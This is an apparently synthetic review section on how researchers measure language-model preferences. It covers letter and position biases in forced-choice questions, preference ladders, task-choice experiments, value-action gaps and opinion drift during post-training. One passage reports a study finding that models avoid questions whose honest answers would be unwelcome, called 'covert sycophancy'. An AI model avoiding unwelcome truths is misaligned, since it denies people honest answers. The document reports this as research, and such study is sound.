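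Direct comparisons with people are rare. *UtilityBench* (2026), a benchmark that accounts for how serious different errors are, includes one. It compares two rankings of 1,500 records by how severe the consequences would be, one from 25 people and one based on language-model judgements. The rankings had a correlation of 0.71. Agreement improved as the researchers combined more judgements, so noise probably explains part of the remaining disagreement. But judging severity is closer to knowing what people consider serious than to choosing between outcomes.

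A human panel could answer the original questions from *Utility Engineering* at modest cost. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more, so one answer to each of the 8,965 pairs would cost at least about $9,000.

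## Whether forced-choice answers reveal stable preferences

Mazeika and colleagues found that a single ranking fits most of a capable model's choices among a fixed set of outcomes. If that ranking reflects a stable preference, it should still hold when an outcome gets slightly better or worse, when researchers swap the order of the options, and when they ask for a free-form answer, but it holds only partly. Larger models probably seem more coherent partly because they are less prone to answering habits, such as always picking option A.

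### Ladders of better and worse outcomes

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) turned outcomes from that earlier study into seven-rung ladders. The original outcome is the middle rung, and one of its desirable features is weaker on the three rungs below and stronger on the three above. The models chose between each rung and each of 30 fixed statements on other subjects, ten times with the rung listed first and ten times with it second.

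A model that prefers better outcomes should choose a higher rung over any given statement at least as often as a lower one. If p₁ to p₇ are the shares of answers that go to the seven rungs, strict monotonicity requires

p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ p₃ ≤ p₄ ≤ p₅ ≤ p₆ ≤ p₇.

With 100 ladders and 30 statements, each model produces 3,000 such curves, and its score is the share that pass.

Take an invented ladder about receiving a generator, which barely works on rung 1 and is excellent on rung 7. The fixed statement is "You receive a kayak". Three models choose the generator this many times out of 20:

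| Rung | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 15 | 18 | Passes |
| Model B | 2 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 9 | 15 | 18 | Fails |
| Model C | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | Passes |

Model B fails because it chose the generator one fewer time on rung 5 than on rung 4. Model C passes even though the generator's quality doesn't affect its choices.

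Across 16 model configurations, the average score was 59.5%, and Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning did best at 80.1%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 comes in three sizes, which scored as follows:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Standard (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning raised the score at every size, and the smallest model with reasoning scored higher than the largest one without it. Size had no consistent effect. Mini scored higher than Standard in both conditions, and Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters (60.0%) and a Mistral model with three billion (58.2%) did about as well as Standard with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation, in which developers train a small model on a larger one's outputs, may make the small model's choices more coherent, but they didn't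 test this.

Reasoning helped less in other model families. It added four points for Opus 4.6 and two for Nemotron 3 Super, but lowered GLM-4.5's score from 79.5% to 70.7%. The paper lists a cap of 150 or 200 output tokens for GPT-5.4's reasoning runs and 3,000 for the other reasoning models, so the lower cap may have cut some of GPT-5.4's reasoning short.

### What a failed ladder means

The strict test treats Model B's one-answer dip the same as a complete reversal, so the study also reports less strict measures. One is the fit (R²) between each curve and the closest curve that only rises or only falls. Model B's fit would be 0.997, and the study's average was 0.932. The study also tested for an upward trend, which was statistically significant for 77.2% of curves. When models compared two rungs of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one about 97% of the time. The models evidently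 recognise which outcomes are better, and their choices against a third option mostly reflect this, but not consistently enough to keep all seven rungs in order.

Chance probably explains few of the failures, because the researchers set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to zero. A model then tends to repeat itself when it sees the same prompt again. If its 20 answers were independent, chance could cause many small dips, and a model whose true probabilities for the seven rungs were those of Model A (10%, 20%, 35% and so on) would pass less than half the time. But the 20 answers are closer to two answers, one for each order, repeated ten times. The trend test is therefore too lenient, because it counts the repeats as independent evidence.

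A letter habit can also cause failures. If a model picks the generator in both orders on rung 5 but answers "A" in both orders on rung 6, its count drops from 20 to 10 and the curve fails because of the letter habit, not because the model dislikes better generators.

Flat curves create the opposite problem. They can be reasonable, since even a poor generator is better than an asteroid impact, but they pass the test trivially. Opus 4.6's average curves were notably flat. With reasoning, 80.1% of its curves passed but only 58.0% had a significant upward trend, so at least 22% passed without one. Across the 16 configurations, the two percentages correlate at −0.54, so models whose choices responded to the ladder more often also tended to fail the strict test more often. A model's rank therefore depends partly on how many of its comparisons were one-sided.

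Models also built and checked the ladders. Opus 4.6 chose the feature to vary and wrote the rungs, people picked out 35 ladders for revision, and GPT-5.5 audited all 146 candidates. The researchers kept a ladder only if GPT-5.5 preferred the better rung in at least 95% of direct comparisons and could sort all seven rungs into the intended order. They were more lenient when checking whether each step changed only the intended feature. Nine ladders clearly passed, 22 failed, and the researchers let the 115 inconclusive ones through to the other checks. Opus 4.6 may have had an advantage on ladders it wrote. But badly ordered ladders should also have confused models in the direct comparisons, where the models made few mistakes.

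The study had no human participants, so we can't tell how often people would pass. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models may be reproducing contradictions in their training text, which would be a kind of inheritance. They note that models did worst on personal freedom and religion, where people disagree, and best on life and species. But personal freedom has only three ladders, religion has one, and life and species has four, which is too few to support the idea.

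### Letters and positions

In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) tested whether 43 models, from 110 million to 175 billion parameters, favored particular answer letters. They used 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey, on topics such as sex, health insurance and employment. They shuffled the answers to each question and measured how much more often a model chose A than the 1/k expected by chance, where k is the number of options. All the models showed some letter bias, and those with up to a few billion parameters often answered almost entirely with one letter.

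An option's letter affected the models' answers more than its position did, especially in small models. When the researchers relabelled option B as "I", small models favoured "I" instead, probably because so many English sentences start with it. Using letters such as R and S weakened the letter effect somewhat, but the models then relied more on position.

These habits produced a false size trend in real data. When the options were in the survey's own order, larger base models spread their answers more evenly, whatever the question, which could easily be mistaken for a sign that they represent a more varied population. The trend vanished when the researchers averaged over all the orders, and base models of every size spread their answers almost evenly. Post-trained models' answers varied more between questions but were still closer to an even spread than to the census.

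The census questions concern facts about people, not values, but Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found much the same with opinion polls. This casts doubt on an earlier finding by Santurkar and colleagues that base models most resembled lower-income, politically moderate, and Protestant or Catholic Americans. Among the income, political and religious groups in those polls, these gave the answers most evenly spread across the options, so a model that answered at random would resemble them too, even if it had inherited none of their opinions.

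### A preference that only seems to strengthen

Suppose four models of different sizes have the same preference. When their answers depend on the options, they choose outcome X over outcome Y 80% of the time. But in a share h of prompts, they answer "A" regardless of the options, and h is smaller for larger models. The probability of choosing X is then 0.8(1 − h) + h when X is option A and 0.8(1 − h) when it is option B. The average over the two orders is 0.8 − 0.3h.

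| Parameters | Habit (h) | X as option A | X as option B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 80% | 96% | 16% | 56% |
| 10 billion | 50% | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| 100 billion | 20% | 84% | 64% | 74% |
| 1,000 billion | 0% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

A researcher who always listed X first would conclude that the preference weakens with size, or that it reverses if they always listed X second. Averaging over both orders corrects the direction, since every average is above 50%, but not the strength. The average rises smoothly from 56% to 80% even though the preference never changes.

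Mazeika and colleagues averaged over both orders of the options and interpreted larger models' greater confidence as a sign that their preferences were becoming more complete. Confidence would also rise, and preference cycles would become rarer, if larger models were less prone to choosing an option because of its letter.

Keeping results for the two orders separate makes it possible to recover the underlying preference. In this example, h is the difference between the two columns, and the preference is the figure for option B divided by 1 − h. For the ten-billion-parameter model, h = 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50, so the preference is 0.40/0.50, which matches the true 80%. But this correction assumes that each answer is based either entirely on the outcomes or entirely on their order. If a slight bias towards A instead decides the answer when two outcomes are close in value, the correction overstates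 the preference.

The estimate is also very imprecise when the habit of answering "A" is strong. With ten answers in each order, the smallest model might choose X nine times when X is option A and once when X is option B, which gives an estimate of 50%. If it chose X once more in each order, the estimate would be 100%. If a model always answers "A", its answers give no information about its preference.

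*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reports a case in which the order of the options diluted a preference. Among items where Llama 3.1 70B made the same choice in both orders, it chose its own product descriptions 83% of the time. Over all trials the figure was only 63%, because the order decided the choice on 72% of the items.

### Letter habits in current models

*When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (Won, Jang and Kim, 2026) tested nine more recent models on 18 dilemmas, mostly 20 times in each order. It calls a dilemma "locked" if a model's most common letter is the same in both orders, which means its choice changes when the options swap labels. A model that answered at random would be locked on roughly six of the 18 dilemmas by chance. With 20 answers in each order, A and B each have a probability of 0.412 of being in the majority, so the same letter wins in both orders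 with probability 2 × 0.412², or about 0.34.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash was locked on all 18 and Claude Opus 4.8 on 11, both clearly above chance. Claude Sonnet 5 was locked on nine, which could be chance. GPT-5.4 was locked on four, Claude Fable 5 on three and GPT-5.5 on none. The habit evidently doesn't just fade as models grow, because the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 was locked on only one.

Results depended heavily on how the researchers accessed a model. Opus 4.8 had 11 locked dilemmas through Anthropic's command-line client, seven through the ordinary API, and four with reasoning switched on. On a scale where 0 means an even split on every dilemma and 1 means always making the same choice, it scored 0.34 through the client and about 0.65 in the other two conditions. An auditor who used only the client would have concluded that the model had rather weak preferences.

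Mazeika and colleagues treat a model's habit of choosing the same letter, whichever option it labels, as a way of expressing indifference. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) lends this some support, since the order of the options affected Qwen 3 and Gemma 4 models mostly when the two were close in value. But indifference doesn't explain why Opus 4.8 made much firmer choices once Won and colleagues changed how they accessed it. Order effects probably reflect indifference in some cases and a failure to consider the options in others, and either can produce an average near 50%.

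It is easier to establish which side a model takes than how firmly it takes it. A fully locked model averages 50%, so it can't appear to take the opposite side from another model. Won and colleagues compared xAI's Grok-3 with each of five other models. They found that dilemmas on which the two models took opposite sides accounted for 73% to 88% of the distance between them, although the margins of error are wide because there were only 18 dilemmas.

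### Forced and free answers

Swapping the options can't correct for the effect of forcing a choice. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave ten models the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with four levels of agreement and no neutral option. When not instructed to pick a level, even the most compliant model failed to pick one about a quarter of the time, and four models never picked one. In a sample of these invalid replies, 95% included a statement that the model could not express an opinion.

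The researchers then asked GPT-3.5 and a small Mistral model to take a clear stance in free text, such as a blog post. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 statements in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed with them in free text, and Mistral did the same with 23. No statement showed the opposite change. Random instability would have produced changes in both directions, so the multiple-choice format probably pushed these models towards agreement.

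Small changes in wording also changed the models' answers. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". It switched between agreeing and disagreeing in this way on 23 of the 62 statements, and Mistral did so on 14. But both models stayed in the questionnaire's libertarian-left quarter under all ten wordings, so their broad leaning was much more stable than their individual answers.

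*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found similar problems in five larger models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The study used 180 survey questions with human answers from 15 countries. Reversing the answer scale, or asking for a number instead of the answer's text, often shifted a model's average answer by more than the standard deviation between the countries (0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1). Changing the format could therefore change which country a model seems to resemble.

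The same researchers revisited the finding that GPT-4o values lives differently by nationality. They had the model compare lives in 11 countries. On a four-point scale without a midpoint, it ranked some countries above others, much as in the original study. When they added a midpoint labelled "No preference", the model chose it for every pair.

Khan and colleagues conclude that the forced-choice format largely creates these answers. But a habit of picking one letter wouldn't by itself produce a ranking of countries when each country appears equally often in both positions, so something about the countries must influence the forced answers. GPT-4o may have learned in post-training that equal value is the proper answer, while keeping slight associations from its training text that appear only when it has to choose. If so, the forced answers help show how a model will respond when it must pick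 someone, and the neutral answers help show what it will say when it doesn't have to. Neither format is better evidence of the model's real preference, but the neutral answers are another reason not to treat a large exchange rate as evidence of a strong preference.

### Preferences that survive rewording

A habit of picking a particular option letter can't explain why rankings fit the most capable models so well. A model that chose only by letter would pick each option in a pair 50% of the time on average, so there would be no ranking to find. GPT-4o's fitted utilities, however, predicted most of its held-out choices. The artefacts therefore cast more doubt on the trend with size than on the coherence of the largest models. The fit also held after translation into seven languages and after changes to capitalisation, phrasing and option labels.

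Trhlik and colleagues tested what changed Llama 3.3 70B's rankings of countries. Paraphrasing the question made a significant difference in 3 of 30 tests. Changing the temperature did so in 8 of 150, about what chance would produce. Changing the writing task in which the choice arose did so in 22 of 60.

The same team fitted utilities to each writing task, and the resulting rankings had an average correlation of 0.96 across tasks. That figure mostly reflects large differences between outcomes, such as curing a disease and nuclear war. Claims that models favour one nationality over another depend on the outcomes about human lives. For those outcomes, the average correlation was 0.88, and for one model it fell to 0.42 between the two most dissimilar tasks.

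Controlling for the known artefacts doesn't necessarily leave a single ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* used both option orders, several wordings and random labels, and its results still favoured several rankings over one. The bare forced-choice question isn't a neutral starting point either. Of the five settings that Trhlik and colleagues used for the utilities, its rankings differed more from the rest than those of any other setting except the Reddit post.

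## Choices between tasks that the model must then carry out

In most of the forced-choice studies so far, a model replied "A" or "B" and the trial ended. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between two tasks and then do the one they chose. Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which they show through choices with consequences, and the two often differ. The models had clear and partly shared preferences, and the researchers argue that training objectives don't explain many of them. But people have some of the same preferences, and the study doesn't compare models with people.

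### Three kinds of choice

The first experiment offered two versions of the same task, one with twice as many items as the other. Three tasks were tedious: converting temperatures, sorting words alphabetically and writing Roman numerals. Three were creative: writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms (such as "Never Actually Starts Anything" for NASA). Most pairs ranged from 5 versus 10 items to 80 versus 160.

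The researchers estimated how often each model chose the shorter version, averaged over a range of output lengths. They then subtracted the rate for creative tasks from the rate for tedious ones, and they call a positive gap tedium aversion. If a model takes the shorter version 75% of the time for tedious tasks and 45% for creative ones, the gap is 0.30. A model that only preferred to write less would choose the shorter version of both and have a gap near zero.

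The second experiment used 180 questions from Quora, in nine categories such as troubleshooting and relationship advice, plus 20 "leisure" questions. To make the leisure questions, the researchers let models write about any topic, then had Llama 3.3 70B write questions that would prompt similar text. Each model made 900 choices between questions from different categories and answered the ones it chose.

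In the third experiment, each model made 720 choices between tasks from different economic sectors, drawn from a set of 180 tasks in GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of professional work. The researchers cut off the work after 300 tokens to save money, but didn't tell the models about this limit.

Many models favoured whichever option came first, or whichever came second. Llama 3.3 70B was the most extreme. Between two equally attractive professional tasks, its odds of choosing the first were 257 to 1. The researchers randomised the order and added a constant, α, to the Bradley–Terry model for being listed first:

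log-odds of choosing the first option = score of first − score of second + α.

Suppose α is worth 200 Elo points and X is 100 points better than Y. The model chooses X 85% of the time when X comes first (a lead of 300 points) and 36% of the time when X comes second (a deficit of 100). The average of 300 and −100 is 100, which is X's true advantage.

This correction works if position shifts every choice by the same amount. If a model instead picks the first option in half of all trials regardless of content, and chooses X in 80% of the rest, the correction gives about 71%. The correction may therefore understate how strong the preferences of position-biased models are.

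### What the models chose

Nearly every model preferred leisure questions, often by hundreds of Elo points, followed by explaining concepts and troubleshooting. All 20 tended to avoid product recommendations and ethical judgements. The top and bottom categories were typically more than 600 points apart, so a model would choose the top one over the bottom one at least 97% of the time. Among professional tasks, models preferred scientific and technical services and avoided real estate, retail and finance.

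Models agreed more about questions than about occupations. The median rank correlation between pairs of models was 0.79 for the ten question types and 0.53 for the nine sectors. With nine sectors, the correlation for a single pair would have to be about 0.7 to be statistically significant, but chance is unlikely to produce a median of 0.53 across 190 pairs.

The researchers also had the models label 514 questions on 15 features, and estimated the effect of each feature with the others held constant.

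| Feature of the question | Effect (Elo points) | Chance of choosing it over an otherwise equal question |
|---|---|---|
| An answer could be very helpful | +204 | 76% |
| An answer carries a high risk of harm | −120 | 33% |
| An honest answer would be unwelcome | −310 | 14% |
| The question is obscene | −463 | 7% |

Wang and colleagues call it "covert sycophancy" when a model avoids giving honest answers that would be unwelcome. Sycophancy usually means telling people what they want to hear, which human feedback can encourage. In this experiment, however, the model always had to leave one of the two questions unanswered, and the researchers didn't test whether its answers to the uncomfortable questions were honest.

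The estimate also relies on each model's own labels, so whatever makes a model avoid a question could also make it label the question as uncomfortable. This can't be the whole explanation, because labels from a vote among all 20 models gave the same broad pattern. Many people also avoid delivering bad news, so the finding is compatible with models inheriting this preference from their training data.

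### Trends with capability

The study measures scale with a capability score, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, on which the 20 models ranged from 12 to 57. On the Quora questions, models with higher scores had fewer preference cycles (r = −0.67) and stronger preferences (r = 0.51). They also had stronger preferences between professional tasks (r = 0.55). These results extend to task choices the trends that Mazeika and colleagues found for world outcomes.

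The cycle counts use the models' raw choices, which include position effects. Without the most position-biased models, the correlation weakens to −0.60 for questions and to −0.25 for professional tasks, which is indistinguishable from zero. Wang and colleagues prefer the unfiltered results because a cycle is incoherent whatever causes it. That is reasonable for judging how predictably a model behaves, but, as with world outcomes, rarer cycles may reflect only weaker position bias.

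Tedium aversion also rose with capability. The correlation was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering and 0.58 among the nine that never do, though the second was not significant. Some of this rise could also come from more capable models choosing less often by position, because the formula for tedium aversion doesn't account for position. A model with a true gap of 0.30 that chose by position alone half the time would show a gap of 0.15.

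### Are these preferences emergent?

Wang and colleagues call a preference emergent if training objectives don't easily explain it. Developers want models to do tedious work and often reward them for it. They have no obvious reason to train a preference for abstract reflection or a dislike of real estate. The researchers suggest that AIs have "private" preferences, much as individual people do.

This is a better argument against deliberate training than against inheritance. Predicting human text is also a training objective, and that text is full of complaints about repetitive work. Many people would also write something reflective if they could write about anything. When the models could choose any topic, an annotating model labelled 336 of their 400 essays "contemplative". The models could have learned these tastes from text without being rewarded for them, and post-training might then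 have failed to remove them.

Post-training could also cause tedium aversion indirectly, by rewarding correct answers. Unlike most of the creative tasks, the tedious ones have right answers. If a model converts each temperature correctly 99% of the time, it has a 45% chance of completing a list of 80 without an error, but only a 20% chance for a list of 160. A model trained to be correct might therefore prefer short lists of conversions but not short lists of metaphors. Tedious tasks that are almost impossible to get wrong would help test this.

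The leisure questions came from text that models already tend to write when nobody gives them a topic, so the preference for these questions is partly the same tendency measured again. Models also sometimes favour model-written text, which could have added to the effect because a model wrote the leisure questions and people wrote the other 180. The researchers did imitate the casual style of real Quora questions, but this may not have removed the bias.

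There is direct evidence that training text can change which tasks a model chooses. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-32B on synthetic documents about how people use AI assistants. Each set of documents covered the same 1,625 situations but gave users a different main motive, such as helping others or exploiting them. The researchers then gave the models a forced choice, adapted from *AI Revealed Preferences*, between tasks that would benefit the user, a third party, the model or nobody. The original model's preference for helping the user over a third party was 1.57 on the study's scale, and it fell to 0.15 after training on the documents about exploitative users.

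The pattern was less clear in an OLMo model, and the experiment concerns who benefits from a task, not how tedious it is. Still, the documents described users' motives, and nobody rewarded the model for choosing one task over another, so a preference that no developer intended can come from the training text. Researchers could test tedium aversion the same way, by training one copy of a model on text in which people enjoy repetitive work and another on text in which they hate it.

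Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested no base models and so can't tell which preferences come from pre-training. If base models already avoid tedious tasks when they continue text about a person at work, the aversion is more likely to be imitation. If it appears only after post-training, the reward for correct answers is a more likely cause.

### What a human comparison would need

Without a human figure, we can't tell whether the rise in tedium aversion brings models closer to people or takes them further away. If the gap grew from 0.05 in weak models to 0.30 in strong ones, a human gap of 0.40 would mean that models were becoming more like people, while a human gap of 0.10 would mean that the strong models were already well above the human level.

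A matched human group would choose between the same tasks, under the same instructions, and then do the work. Token counts are a poor measure of human effort, so the researchers would first have to time other people on each task and then compare tedious and creative tasks that take equally long. People paid a flat fee might choose the shorter version of everything to leave sooner, which would hide any difference between the two kinds of task. Keeping everyone for a session of fixed length would avoid this.

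For the leisure comparison, researchers would first have to let people write freely and then build questions from their essays, because people may prefer different topics from the ones models choose. It would also help to have some participants choose for themselves and others choose as a hired assistant would, since models usually act as assistants.

Such a study needn't be expensive. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, gave ten models and a group of Americans the same values questionnaire and the same kind of everyday dilemmas. They recruited 55 people for about two hours each, kept the 47 who passed attention checks, and spent about $1,300.

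### Does doing the task make the choice costly?

Wang and colleagues argue that a model has a stake in its choice because it has to complete the task. For a person, sorting 160 words takes time and patience that could go to something else. A model has no obvious equivalent, since it doesn't tire and someone else pays for the computing. A model that doesn't reason first also picks its letter before doing any of the work, just as it would in a hypothetical question. Asking the same questions without requiring the work would show whether the requirement affects the model's choices. The design does establish that the choice determines what the model does next, which matters to anyone who uses it.

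A stricter test would measure how strong the preference is. The experiment always offered two lengths of one task, but researchers could offer a choice between 20 temperature conversions and 20 crossword clues, then raise the number of clues to 40 and then 80. The number of clues at which a model switches to the conversions would show how much extra work it accepts to avoid converting temperatures.

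*Value Leakage* (2026) comes closer to measuring how much effort a model will spend on a preference. It counted how often models kept trying to send a donation during an agentic task, and found that their persistence depended on who would receive it. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the 300-turn limit in 106 of 850 runs.

Zhou and Ackerman found that models didn't write better when success would fund an outcome they ranked highly, but did write worse when success would fund a harmful cause. In the harmful case, judges preferred the models' work only 40.5% of the time over work with no outcome attached. The researchers picked causes that developers had probably trained models to oppose. Consequences can evidently affect the quality of a model's work, but an outcome's high place in the model's fitted ranking isn't enough to produce that effect.

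### What models say they value and what they choose

Other studies compare the values that models state with the actions they select. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) asked models whether they agreed with 56 values, such as loyalty and social power, in 132 combinations of country and topic. The models then chose between two written actions, one expressing the value and one going against it. The two answers conflicted in 14% to 19% of cases, depending on the model.

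The paper's main measure, an F1 score, makes the gap look larger because it reflects how well the two answers match on the minority of cases where a model disagrees with a value. GPT-3.5 scored only 0.18, although its answers matched 81% of the time. If models agreed with 70% to 80% of the values in each task but their two answers were unrelated, the answers would conflict in 32% to 42% of cases. The stated values therefore do predict the chosen actions, though imperfectly. In 97% of its conflicts, GPT-3.5 rejected a value but chose the action that expressed it. The question format may partly explain this pattern, as it may for the one-sided changes that Röttger and colleagues found. The models selected these actions but never carried them out.

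Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) inferred models' values from medical decisions in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* They asked models how likely a patient was to have a disease and, separately, whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. For example, if missing a disease is four times as bad as a false alarm, and deferring isn't possible, a model should diagnose whenever the probability is above 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. The models' own reports of how bad each error was predicted 24% to 58% of their decisions, whereas severities inferred from the decisions predicted 61% to 82%. The inferred severities have an advantage because the researchers fitted them to those decisions. But the lowest figure for self-reports, 24% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, is worse than guessing among the three options, which would be right about a third of the time.

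Models' descriptions of their own character are not much better. In *EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025), eight models rated their own kindness from 1 to 7, and models also judged one another's answers without knowing which model wrote them. Grok 4 gave itself a 7 but came sixth in the judgements, while Claude 4 Sonnet gave itself the lowest rating, 6.13, and came third. Across the eight models, the rank correlation between self-ratings and judgements is about 0.4.

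The mismatch also appears in games with payoffs. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted preferences to models' answers and used them to predict the models' choices in the final round. The predictions were most consistently wrong about the model's own payoff. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that the gap between moral judgement and behaviour widens sharply when models act as autonomous agents.

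People's choices also differ from what they say they value, so the same gap in models isn't necessarily a divergence from people. Huang and colleagues found that questionnaire answers correlated with choices in the dilemmas at 0.32 for models and 0.41 for people. With only ten values to correlate, that difference is too small to mean much. The average model's choices also correlated with the average person's at 0.99. However, the models reproduced almost none of the variation among people. Correlations between individual people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98, while any two models correlated at 0.99 or more in the dilemmas.

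Even the match with the average may be weak evidence about values, because some of the possible actions, which GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 wrote, are better advice than others. In one dilemma, a separated parent is upset that their son will meet his father's new girlfriend. The parent could propose a meeting to revisit the co-parenting agreement, or use their position as a parent to insist on being consulted. People and models with quite different values could easily choose the meeting.

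## How post-training changes a model's opinions

A base model and the assistant made from it are the same size and learned from the same pre-training text, so most differences between their opinions must come from post-training or from how researchers question them. In the most careful comparison so far, post-trained models resembled the American public less than their base models did, although most of them could describe the public's opinions better. Studies that follow models through post-training attribute much of the change to supervised fine-tuning, often on text that other models wrote.

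### Playing a respondent and estimating the public

Santurkar and colleagues found in 2023 that base models' answers matched Americans' survey answers more closely than post-trained models' answers did. But base models spread their answers almost evenly across the answer letters, which could produce this result by itself.

Grief-Albert and colleagues avoided this problem by having models answer their 59 economic questions in free text. They gave base models an interview transcript that ended just before the participant's reply, and told post-trained models to answer as a survey participant. Each model wrote 100 replies per question, and another model matched the replies to the four answer options. In a separate task, they gave the models the options and asked them to estimate the percentage of people who had chosen each one.

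The researchers tested both tasks for the general public and for six groups, such as Democrats, Protestants and very conservative people. These are the average errors for Qwen3 14B:

| Task and measure | Base model | Post-trained model | Even spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing respondents, total variation | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.271 |
| Playing respondents, Wasserstein | 0.457 | 0.703 | 0.582 |
| Estimating answers, total variation | 0.236 | 0.213 | 0.271 |
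| Estimating answers, Wasserstein | 0.492 | 0.422 | 0.582 |

Post-training made Qwen slightly better at estimating people's answers but much worse at producing similar answers itself. It had the same effects on the larger of two Olmo 3 models. The smaller one also became much worse at producing similar answers, but its estimates were about as accurate as before. Post-trained Qwen did worst when it played very conservative people. Its answers were about one step away from theirs on the four-option scale, twice the error it would have made by spreading its answers evenly across the options.

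The two kinds of model received different prompts, which may explain some of the gap. The model that matched replies to options agreed with a human annotator on only 74% of a sample. But in a separate test that used the probabilities of the answer letters, the base models also did better at every size of Qwen3 from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

The larger Olmo base model did not resemble the public more than the smaller one. The model with 32 billion parameters was better at estimating survey answers than the one with seven billion (a total variation distance of 0.223 against 0.278) but slightly worse at playing respondents (0.274 against 0.248). Two models are too few to establish a trend. The survey also dates from 2019, while the models' training text runs to 2024 or 2025.

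### Differences between groups

The same study compared how far apart the six groups' answers were in people and in models. The differences between groups averaged about 70% of the human size in base models and about twice the human size in post-trained models. If Democrats and Republicans differed by 20 points on a question, a typical base model would show a gap of 14 points and a typical post-trained model a gap of about 40. The base models were also better at reproducing which groups were furthest apart.

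The 70% figure probably overstates how well the base models do. With about 100 replies per question, two samples from the same evenly spread distribution would differ by about 0.10 in total variation by chance. This noise adds to the measured difference between groups, so the base models' real differences are probably smaller than the measured ones.

### Why better estimates can accompany worse imitation

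Suppose 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of people choose the four answers to a question, and a model has learned these figures exactly. If asked to estimate the percentages, it can give all four correctly in a single reply. But if it plays a respondent and always gives the most likely answer, the total variation distance between its answers and people's answers is 0.60.

An estimation task has a correct answer, so a model can do well by giving the same reply every time. To reproduce a population's answers, the model has to vary its replies in the right proportions, and reward training tends to reduce that variation.

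Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest another explanation, based on the persona account. A post-trained model may answer as the Assistant playing a Democrat or a Protestant, which would make its answers more uniform and stereotyped than a base model's. They acknowledge that a loss of variety alone could also explain their results.

Questions on which two groups' majorities agree could help separate these explanations. Suppose 70% of one group and 55% of another say yes. A model that always gives each group's majority answer would say yes for both, and the 15-point difference would disappear. If the figures were 55% and 45%, the same model would turn a 10-point difference into a 100-point one. Stereotyped role-play could exaggerate the difference in both cases. The study's published averages combine questions on which the majorities agree with questions on which they disagree.

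Two other studies compared the values of base and post-trained models. *DailyDilemmas* (Chiu, Jiang and Choi, 2024) used 1,360 everyday dilemmas in which each action expresses certain values. The base version of Llama 3 70B slightly favoured traditional values, with a score of 3.64%, and the post-trained version was almost neutral at 0.08%. The study didn't collect people's choices, so we can't tell whether post-training brought the model closer to them.

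*Whose Norms?* (2026) found that post-trained Llama and Qwen models were more permissive of personal preferences than their base versions, with a larger change in Llama. Because it compared only finished models and their developers' descriptions of the training, it can't show what caused the difference.

### Following opinions through fine-tuning

Comparing only finished models also doesn't show when an opinion changed. For *Value Drifts*, researchers fine-tuned four base models, two from Llama 3 and two from Qwen3, and saved copies during training. Each copy answered 550 questions on 11 topics, such as abortion, immigration and the death penalty. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting the topic, opposing it or staying neutral, and it matched the researchers' own judgement on 92 of 100 answers.

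The study mainly measures how much a stance changes and how quickly. Drift magnitude is the stance's share at the end of a training stage minus its share at the start. If support for immigration rises from 30% to 45%, the magnitude is 0.15. Drift time is the fraction of the stage that passes before the share comes within the margin of error of its highest or lowest point.

The researchers compared two fine-tuning datasets. WildChat contains real conversations between people and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and Alpaca contains instructions and answers that another OpenAI model wrote. The three-billion-parameter Llama model's answers changed as follows, in percentage points:

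| Topic and dataset | Support | Neutral | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration, WildChat | −12 | +38 | −26 |
| Immigration, Alpaca | +15 | +1 | −15 |
| Abortion, WildChat | −30 | +73 | −43 |
| Abortion, Alpaca | +15 | +10 | −25 |

Training on WildChat made the model mostly neutral, while training on Alpaca made it more supportive. The datasets lean the same way, with 72.3% of WildChat's examples on these topics neutral and 67% of Alpaca's supportive. Both versions started from the same base model, so the choice of dataset must have caused the difference between them.

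Most of the change on WildChat happened very early. The drift time for neutral answers about immigration was 0.09, which is roughly when the researchers saved their first checkpoint, so the real change may have been faster than they could measure.

Much of what the study calls value drift is a shift towards neutral answers. Neutral answers about abortion rose by 73 percentage points, so the base model must have taken a side at least 73% of the time. When asked whether abortion should be legal and free in all circumstances, the base model supported this for the first three months of pregnancy. After training on WildChat, the model replied that it had no personal opinions and summarised both sides, whereas after training on Alpaca it agreed with the statement.

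Neutrality makes the model less like a population in which most people take a side, though it may be a sensible policy for an assistant. The study has no human baseline, so it measures how far opinions moved but not whether they moved closer to human opinions or further from them.

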